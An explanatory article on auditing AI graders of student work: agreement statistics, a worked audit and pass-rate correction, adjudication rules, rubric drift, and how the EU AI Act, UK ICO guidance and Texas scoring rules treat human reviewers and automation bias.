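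The grading scale also affects agreement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. Overall, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. An organisation that changes its scale and its AI grader in the same term won't know which change improved agreement.

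### Human–human agreement as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.65 between an AI grader and a person is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people agree on the same work. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), the average kappa was 0.646 between an LLM judge and human experts and 0.696 between pairs of experts, so the LLM agreed with the experts almost as well as they agreed with each other. If the experts' kappa had been 0.90, the LLM's 0.646 would have been a poor result.

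When people often disagree with each other, a model can too easily match their level of agreement. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.46 on one of the scores, and the LLM judges reached 0.48 against the human labels. The judges did as well as a person, but the score may be too unreliable to use, whoever assigns it. An organisation in this position should improve the rubric or train its graders before it worries about the AI.

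Both figures must also come from similar work. One judge in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* had a kappa of 0.76 on reports by professionals but 0.47 on machine-written ones. A good average over several criteria can hide poor agreement on one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used seven criteria. Its best judge had an overall kappa of 0.75 against the human consensus, but the values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across judges and criteria.

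#### Tests of whether a model can replace a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn this comparison into a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test uses at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or the absent person agrees better with the others.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla give an answer 4, 4 and 3, and the model gives it 4. With Carla left out, the model matches both remaining scores and Carla matches neither, so the model wins. With Ana left out, the model and Ana each match one of the two remaining scores, which is a tie. Over all items, let $\rho_f$ be the share on which the model does at least as well as the absent person, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if

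$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed with some way of prompting it.

This test requires the same people to score every item, which is awkward for an exam board with dozens of part-time scorers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human scores for each item, replaces one with the model's score, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. For example, if agreement among people is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so agreement with the model included must stay above 0.67.

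Across 20 datasets and 18 LLMs, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). This rose to 47% when each model used its best prompting technique, though picking the best of several techniques probably inflates this figure. Passing on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass on another. About 100 items are often enough to run the test locally. But both tests measure only agreement, so a model can pass by making the same mistakes as the people it would replace.

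### A worked audit

An AI grader passes 700 of 1,000 answers and fails 300. The organisation draws 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails at random, and a human reviewer scores them without seeing the AI's verdicts. The reviewer disagrees with 10 of the passes and 20 of the fails. For now, we assume the reviewer is always right.

If 10% of the sampled passes are wrong, then about 70 of the 700 passes in the full batch are wrong. If 20% of the sampled fails are wrong, then about 60 of the 300 fails are.

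| | Should pass | Should fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passed | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| AI failed | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The estimated true pass rate is 69%, almost the same as the AI's 70%, but about 130 of the AI's verdicts are wrong. The 70 undeserved passes and 60 undeserved fails nearly cancel out in the total, so an organisation that compared only the pass rates would conclude that the AI grader was nearly perfect.

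Agreement is 87%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.70 × 0.69 + 0.30 × 0.31 = 0.576, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.87 - 0.576}{1 - 0.576} \approx 0.69.$$

#### Sampling error

These figures rest on only 200 answers. The standard error of the estimated pass rate is

$$\sqrt{0.7^2 \times \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100} + 0.3^2 \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 0.024,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 74%. The number of wrong verdicts has the same standard error, so it probably lies between about 83 and 177. Agreement could be anywhere from 82% to 92%, and kappa from roughly 0.59 to 0.80. The audit shows that the AI grader makes many errors, but it can't show whether the grader is slightly too harsh or slightly too lenient overall. Halving the interval would take about four times as many readings.

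The reader's own errors add to this. A reader who misjudges one answer in 20 at random would disagree with about 43 of the 870 correct AI verdicts and agree with about 6 of the 130 wrong ones. The audit would report about 167 errors instead of 130. A second blind reading of the 30 disputed answers would remove many of the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the AI errors that the first reader accepted.

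#### The same audit with anchored reviewers

Now suppose the reviewers see the AI's verdicts and miss half of the errors. They find 5 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails in the sample, which suggests 35 + 30 = 65 errors in the batch. Agreement appears to be 93.5% and kappa about 0.85. The AI grader hasn't changed, and the estimated pass rate barely moves, from 69% to 69.5%. The same effect raised GPT-4's F1 score when annotators had seen its labels.

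A larger sample would make the organisation more confident in a wrong figure, because 2,000 anchored readings from a larger batch would give a narrow interval around 93.5%.

### Correcting a pass rate

The audit can also help with later batches that nobody has checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It needs the AI grader's sensitivity, $q_1$, which is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, which is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the AI's pass rate will be

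$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

The first term is the good answers that it passes, and the other is the bad answers that it passes by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the audit, $q_1$ is 630/690 = 0.913 and $q_0$ is 240/310 = 0.774. Suppose the next class is weaker and the AI grader passes only 50% of its answers. The corrected pass rate is (0.5 + 0.774 − 1) / (0.774 + 0.913 − 1), or about 40%. Someone who assumed that 10% of passes and 20% of fails would be wrong, as in the audit, would get 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%, adjusting the rate up when it should go down. A weaker class gives more bad answers that the grader can wrongly pass, so a larger share of the passes will be wrong.

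The organisation has to scale the sample counts up to the full batch before calculating sensitivity and specificity, because the sample contained equal numbers of passes and fails and the batch did not. The sample of 200 contained 110 good answers, of which the AI had passed 90, and 90 bad ones, of which it had failed 80. Using 90/110 and 80/90 directly in the formula is an easy mistake to make, and would put the first batch's true pass rate at 83% instead of 69%.

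The correction also assumes that the AI grader's error rates on good answers and on bad answers are the same in both batches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$, the denominator of the formula. In the audit, $J$ is 0.69. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one percentage point into an error of about 11 points. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to the other model's answers produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

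A school should measure sensitivity and specificity again for a new type of question or a very different group of students. If the AI grader's errors depend on something the school can record, such as the length of an answer, Lee and colleagues suggest grouping answers by that feature, correcting the results for each group separately, and then averaging them. The same approach works for more than two grades, using a full table that compares true grades with AI-assigned ones.

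Human scores are sometimes more useful without the AI's. Lee and colleagues estimated the accuracy of seven LLM judges on comparisons of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for their correction to give a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. In the audit above, combining the two did help. The margin was 4.7 points, whereas 200 random human readings alone would have given about 6.4. In either case, the correction fixes only the overall pass rate, and the 130 wrong verdicts remain until someone reads those answers.

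### Errors on which the human and the AI agree

An organisation may have one person score every answer blind and then review only the answers on which that person and the AI grader disagree. This misses any error they both make.

Suppose that the AI grader is wrong on 130 of 1,000 pass/fail verdicts, the reader is wrong on 80, and both are wrong on 40 of the same answers. Then only the AI is wrong on 90 answers and only the reader is wrong on 40, so they disagree on 130 and agree on 870. Even if an expert settles all 130 disagreements correctly, 40 wrong verdicts will remain among the agreements, and the records won't show which ones they are.

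If the two graders made their errors independently, they would share only about 10 errors and disagree on 190 answers. Sharing more errors raises their agreement from 81% to 87% and quadruples the number of errors that survive the review. Graders are especially likely to make the same errors when both use the same faulty answer key, or when both reward long, fluent answers that say little.

Reviewing only the answers that the AI grader flags as doubtful has a similar weakness. Suppose it flags 200 of the 1,000 answers, and these include 60 of its 130 errors. Reviewers correct all 60. If the organisation takes the error rate among flagged answers as typical, it will report 30%. If it assumes the other answers are all correct, it will report 6%. The true rate was 13%, and 70 errors remain among the 800 unreviewed answers.

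Flags and disagreements are still good places to look for errors to correct. To measure how many errors there are, the organisation also needs a random sample of everything else. If it rechecked 100 of the 870 agreed answers, it would expect to find four or five errors, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. An experienced grader should do the rechecking, working through the rubric line by line, since another hurried reader might be fooled by the same fluent answers.

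### Settling a disagreement

The following procedure applies when the AI grader gives an answer a 4 and the reviewer gives it a 2. It combines precautions against the influences found in earlier experiments, but no one has tested the whole procedure.

1. Another person scores the answer blind.
2. An adjudicator reads the answer, then sees all the scores in random order, without knowing which came from the AI.
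3. Each score comes with a reason in the same short form: a line of the rubric and the words in the answer that satisfy it or fall short. An AI's usual rationale would give away its source by its style.
4. The adjudicator chooses a score and records the cause of the disagreement.
5. If the rubric was unclear or the item was faulty, the person responsible for it makes the correction, and graders rescore every answer that the change could affect.

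The final step must include answers on which the AI and the reviewer agreed. If the department decides that "about twice" counts as a number, some students will have lost 2 points because both graders assumed it didn't.

#### Simpler rules

If each of 130 disagreements takes a second reader three minutes and an adjudicator another three, the procedure takes 13 hours in total. Simpler rules take less time, and we can compare some of them using the previous example, in which the AI made 130 errors, the reader made 80, and they shared 40.

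| Rule | Wrong verdicts that remain |
|---|---|
| Keep the AI's verdict | 130 |
| Take the majority of the AI, the reader and a second AI model | 105 |
| Keep the reader's verdict | 80 |
| Take the majority of the AI, the reader and a second person | 61 |
| Have an expert settle every disagreement correctly | 40 |

For the majority votes, I assume that the second model repeats 60 of the 90 errors that only the first model made and 5 of the 40 that only the reader made. I assume that the second person repeats 9 of the 90 and 12 of the 40.

 

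Always siding with the human reader, as Texas does, works well when the reader is clearly more accurate than the AI. It fails when the reader is tired, poorly trained or worse at the task than the AI. In the example, it overrides the AI's correct verdict on 40 answers.

A majority vote works when the voters make different mistakes. Models often make the same mistakes, so adding a second model can be worse than trusting the human reviewer, because the two models can outvote a reviewer who is right. A second person is a better tiebreaker but costs more. No vote can correct an error that the model and the reviewer share.

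Averaging doesn't work for pass/fail verdicts, but it suits essay marks when both graders are unbiased and their errors are random. If each is typically off by 10 points, their average will typically be off by about 7. Averaging fails when one score is a plain mistake. If the human gave a 2 and the AI gave a 4 because it overlooked two sign errors, the average of 3 gives the student a point that no reading of the answer supports. And if an AI grader is too harsh, averaging corrects only half of the bias.

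Another option is to take the lower score. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses this rule to avoid giving too much credit to incomplete explanations. That may be sensible in research where undeserved credit is the main concern, but in an exam students would lose marks whenever the harsher grader scored them too low by mistake.

An organisation can combine these rules. It might average essay marks that differ by a few points and use adjudication only for large gaps and for any disagreement that decides whether a student passes.

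#### Checking that a clearer rubric helped

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether agreement among AI graders is a meaningful check on a revised rubric. They identified the rubric clauses on which five LLM judges disagreed most, and had an LLM rewrite those clauses without seeing any human scores. They tried this on news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues.

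For the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two graders. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had little effect, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve; their correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

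The rewritten clauses may have led the judges to share an interpretation that the experts didn't have. In the biology example, an LLM might clarify the rubric by requiring a numeral. Every AI grader would then reject "about twice", and they would agree perfectly even if the teacher had meant to accept it. Someone who knows what the question should test has to approve the revision, and new blind human scores are needed to check whether it helped.

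### Criteria that change during grading

People don't always know what they are looking for until they have seen some answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call the resulting change in criteria "criteria drift". They watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for an LLM that extracted names from 100 tweets. The participants defined criteria and graded some of the LLM's outputs as good or bad.

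Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most items were. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice gave a bad grade mainly to stay consistent with earlier grades.

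The study was small, and its participants invented their own criteria, whereas an exam usually starts with a fixed rubric. But the teacher from the earlier biology example, who listed three acceptable limitations, may meet a fourth in the 50th answer. If the teacher accepts it from then on, two students who wrote the same thing will get different scores. The AI grader, still using the old rubric, will start to disagree with the teacher halfway through the batch even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

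This kind of drift differs from fatigue because the later standard may be the better one. The aim is to let the rubric improve early and then apply it equally to everyone. Reviewers could score about 20 varied answers, discuss the surprises and revise the rubric before the main grading begins. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study also recommended looking at 20 examples first. Once the main grading begins, each change to the rubric gets a date and a version number, and graders rescore the earlier answers it affects.

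To check for unrecorded changes in the scoring criteria, a reviewer can rescore 20 early answers blind at the end. If five answers that earned no point for a limitation now earn one, the reviewer's reasons should reveal the new criterion. Reviewers should also revise the rubric before they see the AI's scores, because afterward they may reinterpret a criterion to fit a score they would have rejected before.

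### When more than one score is defensible

Some disagreements, such as whether an uneven essay deserves a 3 or a 4, remain after everyone has read the answer carefully and agreed on what the rubric means. Recording only one score as correct makes an AI grader that chose the other look wrong.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three things that affect a human rating: which ratings the person would accept after careful thought, lapses of attention, and the choice the person makes when forced to pick only one. They write this as

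$$O = F(E\,\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ describes how many people would accept each set of ratings, $E$ describes their lapses, and $F$ describes how they pick one rating from a set. $O$ is the distribution of recorded ratings.

Suppose ten graders would all accept either a 3 or a 4 for an essay. If they must choose one score, eight give it a 4 and two give it a 3. An AI grader that gives it a 3 matches only two of the ten, although all ten would have accepted its score. A grader's habit of choosing the higher score when in doubt then looks like a disagreement about the essay.

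Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people for every rating they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial LLMs on rating whether online comments were toxic. The model that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by accounting for multiple acceptable ratings. Judgments of toxicity are especially contested, so the difference may be smaller for short science answers.

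In an audit of essay scores, readers could write down their preferred score and any other score they would accept. If the AI grader matches the preferred score on 62 of 100 essays and another acceptable score on 22, only the remaining 16 need adjudication. Readers must record their scores before seeing the AI's, so that it can't anchor them. The organisation should also check how wide the ranges are, because a reader who accepts anything from 2 to 5 will rarely disagree with an AI grader, and their agreement is then little evidence that the AI's score is right.

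Keeping several ratings is also useful when groups of people judge differently for good reasons. An AI grader can agree well with a large pool of annotators while disagreeing with a small group within it. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running their replacement test separately for each group. For example, if teachers from bilingual schools read certain phrases differently from their colleagues, pooling the scores could hide that the AI grader agrees only with the majority.

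A student still needs one grade, so the organisation has to decide in advance how to choose between acceptable scores. It could keep the AI's score whenever it falls within the readers' range, which takes little effort but makes doubtful cases depend on how strictly the AI marks. It could take the average, or it could give students the higher score, which is generous but raises overall results. Near a pass mark, the choice may determine whether a student passes, so the rule should be public and apply to every student, including those who don't appeal.

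## What published guidance and law ask of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, names automation bias as a danger for the people who oversee them. Its oversight rules will cover many AI graders in schools and universities from December 2027. Data-protection law also treats a decision differently if a person has only rubber-stamped it. Both laws cover many kinds of decision, including loans and job applications, so an organisation has to work out how they apply to grading an exam answer.

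### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to deliver it in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
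- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop it safely.

The software would have to let the reviewer change the 4 out of 5 that the AI grader gave the physics answer. The provider would also have to explain the grader's weaknesses, such as any tendency to overlook sign errors. But the article doesn't specify whether the reviewer should see the score before reading the answer, how long the review should take, or what happens if a second reader disagrees.

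Laux and Ruschemeier explain that under Article 26(2), the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

Article 14 requires a second person only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Both people are checking an answer the system has already given, so even this isn't blind scoring.

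#### Which AI graders count as high-risk

The Act lists evaluating learning outcomes as a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, this covers systems that propose grades for tests, quizzes and exams that count towards a final evaluation. It also covers a learning assistant that mainly gives students feedback, if teachers use its reports to decide end-of-term grades. A pronunciation tool that only helps students practise is outside the list, and so is an LLM judge that only rates chatbots, because it doesn't evaluate anyone's learning.

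A provider can't avoid these rules by having a teacher confirm every grade. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act*, so the final version may differ.

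Some tools, such as a program that averages grades, are exempt because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. But the draft treats components that work together as a single system. If an LLM decides which points an answer has earned and a simple program adds them up, the program's exemption wouldn't cover the whole system.

Another exempt tool reviews human judgments by checking teachers' grades for unusual patterns. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 58, the tool flags the mark as low for that teacher, and a human assessor raises it to 64. The flag may have anchored the assessor. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such exemptions ignore automation bias, and that providers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. Article 14, including its clause on automation bias, does not apply to exempt tools.

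#### When the rules apply

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

Even before 2027, organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A school could meet this duty with a general course on how chatbots work, but such courses have had mixed results in trials.

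### What the clause on automation bias requires

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that it requires awareness of the bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. They still argue that a provider should have to find out whether its measures work, because the same article requires oversight to be effective. They therefore reject the conclusion a provider might draw, that a paragraph in the manual is enough.

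The two readings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose every reviewer at a school has read and signed a leaflet on automation bias, but together they catch only 3 of 20 seeded errors. The leaflet meets the requirement on the narrow reading, but on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the 17 missed errors are a reason to ask whether it had any effect.

The clause also places the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias. A provider can design a clear screen and write good instructions, but it can't stop a school from giving one tired teacher 400 essays. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes they control, but the Act doesn't state this outright.

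They also see a risk of too much suspicion. Because the clause mentions only overreliance, a cautious provider might encourage reviewers to reject more of the system's output. For example, a grading program could show "This score may be wrong" beside every score. Reviewers might then catch a few more errors but wrongly change many correct scores, particularly if the AI grader is usually right.

#### Why the wording is so general

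The clause was already in the European Commission's first draft in April 2021, but Laux and Ruschemeier found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain it. The European Parliament had given a fuller account, warning that people might trust AI more than their own judgment. It also noted that, in experiments, AI had gained more autonomy than its intended supporting role allowed, while people missed chances to develop their skills. It therefore called for human oversight based on appropriate training. The final Act's recitals, the passages that explain a law's purpose, no longer include this reasoning.

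Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the wording may be weak because researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias and how to reduce it, though the drafters did not give this reason. They add that a fixed list of measures for all high-risk systems would miss important differences between settings. For example, a measure that suits border control may be useless for assessing essays.

### Proving that the bias caused an error

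Suppose a student fails an exam because a teacher approved an AI grader's 2 for an answer that deserved a 4. To blame automation bias, the student would have to show that the teacher would have given a higher score without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision is rarely enough to show this, and that recreating the review as an experiment would usually cost too much.

The experiment with tutors shows how hard a single case would be to prove. Tutors misjudged 66.0% of messages when they saw a wrong verdict from GPT-4, and 51.6% of the same kind of message without it. If we assume that seeing a wrong verdict never helped anyone, the share of errors it caused is

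$$\frac{66.0 - 51.6}{66.0} \approx 22\%.$$

The tutors would have made the other 78% of the errors anyway. GPT-4 clearly influenced the group, but it probably didn't cause any one error. A court that required the student's explanation to be more likely true than not would reject it, unless there was evidence about that particular teacher or answer.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on experts, who could examine reviewers' working conditions, the information they received and the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps are useful in extreme cases, such as when a reviewer approves a two-page essay in three seconds. But in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent about as long on the decisions they got wrong as on those they got right, so ordinary time stamps are weak evidence of how well someone reviewed.

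A blind score would be better evidence. If the software had recorded the teacher's own score of 4 before showing the AI's 2, everyone could see that the teacher had changed it afterwards. The teacher might still have had a good reason for the change, so the software should record the reason too.

### A European standard in preparation

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains that these turn legal requirements into technical specifications, and that following them will help providers demonstrate compliance. One purpose of the delay to December 2027 is to give the standards committee time to publish them.

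The German standards institute DIN published the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The contents page lists a clause on awareness of automation bias, followed by one on testing for it. The testing clause could matter more, because a test would show whether awareness had any effect. But both clauses fit on one page, so they are unlikely to describe a test in much detail. The draft also has clauses on training material and on overriding the system. Its clause on keeping reviewers independent is in the part about remote biometric identification, so it wouldn't apply to AI graders.

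Testing whether oversight works is unusual in product regulation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests don't easily handle human oversight requirements. An inspector can see on the screen that a program has an override button, but needs seeded cases or a comparison with blind scores to find out whether reviewers use it when they should. Laux and Ruschemeier say that empirically testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A checklist that psychologists have verified would be cheaper.

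Until the standards are final, national bodies offer provisional advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) and plans to revise them as the standards and the Commission's guidelines develop.

### Meaningful human involvement in data-protection law

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that special rules apply when an organisation uses personal information to make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement. An exam result that decides a university place would probably count as significant, while a weekly quiz probably wouldn't.

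The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires that a reviewer be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it is appropriate does not meet this standard. A teacher who approves 200 scores in ten minutes spends three seconds on each, and would probably fail even with full authority to change them.

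A random read-behind is also not enough for most students. If people read 10% of the essays before the results go out, nobody has influenced the grades on the other 90%. This doesn't make the grading unlawful, but the organisation would have to follow the rules for automated decisions, including the required safeguards.

Organisations often overestimate how much their reviewers do. When the ICO looked at recruitment, many employers said their software only supported human decisions. The ICO's evidence suggested that the software was often making the decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. A school that describes its AI grader as an assistant could be making the same mistake.

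The ICO had been more specific in 2019. It expected reviewers to weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. It also warned that automation bias could cause a system with a human reviewer to count as solely automated. In grading, considering the input data would mean reading the student's answer as well as the AI grader's rationale.

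*Data Subject Rights*, guidance from Abu Dhabi's financial free zone (ADGM), similarly says that a person must interpret the result meaningfully before applying it to anyone, and that training is of the utmost importance for this.

EU data-protection law may be stricter than the AI Act on this point. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court considered whether an automated score had been decisive for a loan, even though a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under data-protection law. If teachers nearly always approve an AI grader's scores, the court's reasoning might apply to exams too.

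### Rules from testing agencies and developers

State testing agencies give scorers much more specific instructions than these laws give reviewers. The table compares the legal texts with Texas's scoring rules.

| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | ICO's test of meaningful involvement | Texas scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind scoring | Not required | Not required | People don't see the engine's score |
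| Training | Required, but with little on its content | Requires competence, not a particular course | Scorers study answers with agreed scores, practise and pass a test |
| Time per case | Not specified | Not specified | Not part of the adjudication rules |
| Authority to overrule | Required | Required | The human score replaces the engine's |
| Disagreement | No procedure | No procedure | An expert settles large gaps between two people's essay scores |

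The Texas rules cover scoring, but not reviewing an AI verdict that is already visible. A teacher whose software displays a proposed grade would need additional instructions, such as when to open the AI's rationale.

Developers and public institutes have concentrated on measuring the AI grader. Cambium's agreement criteria for the Texas engine and the UK AI Security Institute's statistical model both help an organisation decide whether to use an AI grader, but neither covers how a reviewer should check an individual score. *Pensieve Grader* includes a setting that hides the AI's grade to allow blind scoring, but the instructor decides whether to use it.

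### How well the evidence supports these recommendations

Some of these recommendations have support from experiments, while others rest on professional practice or legal principle.

| Recommendation | Where it appears | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Be aware of automation bias | AI Act | Asks only for awareness. General warnings reduced errors in one easy task, but literacy courses had mixed results |
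| Know the system's limitations | AI Act | Some experimental support, mainly for practice with feedback |
| Have the competence to judge the work | AI Act, ICO | Training in scoring made job performance ratings more accurate. Untested on reviews of AI grades |
| Have the authority to overrule | AI Act, ICO | Legal principle. Not enough by itself in experiments |
| Weigh up the evidence before the decision takes effect | ICO | Judging first improved people's first judgment, but didn't clearly protect their final one |
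| Score blind | Texas | Professional practice, with experimental support for hiding the AI's answer |
| Send large disagreements to an expert | Texas | Professional practice |

Both the AI Act and the ICO call for reviewers to have the authority to overrule the AI, but people in the experiments usually had it already. The physicians in Pakistan were free to ignore ChatGPT's recommendations, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Reviewers need this authority to correct errors, but it does little to help them when they haven't noticed that anything is wrong.

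Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to override a score, but they will probably do so less often if changing it takes much more work than approving it, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

The time available for each case gets less attention, although a reviewer can't compare an essay with a rubric in a few seconds. No single minimum would suit both a one-line answer and a long essay. An organisation could instead time a few competent people as they score a sample blind, then use the result to plan workloads. If they typically need four minutes per essay, 100 essays will take almost seven hours, and a reviewer given two hours would have to skip most of the reading.

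The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias could lead to better evidence if the tests count both the wrong AI judgments that reviewers accept and the right ones that they overturn. Suppose reviewers check 20 wrong scores and 80 right ones. With one program, they miss 8 wrong scores and change 2 right ones to wrong ones. With another, which puts a warning beside every score, they miss 4 and change 16. The second program would do better on a test that measured only overreliance, although it leaves 20 students with the wrong score instead of 10.
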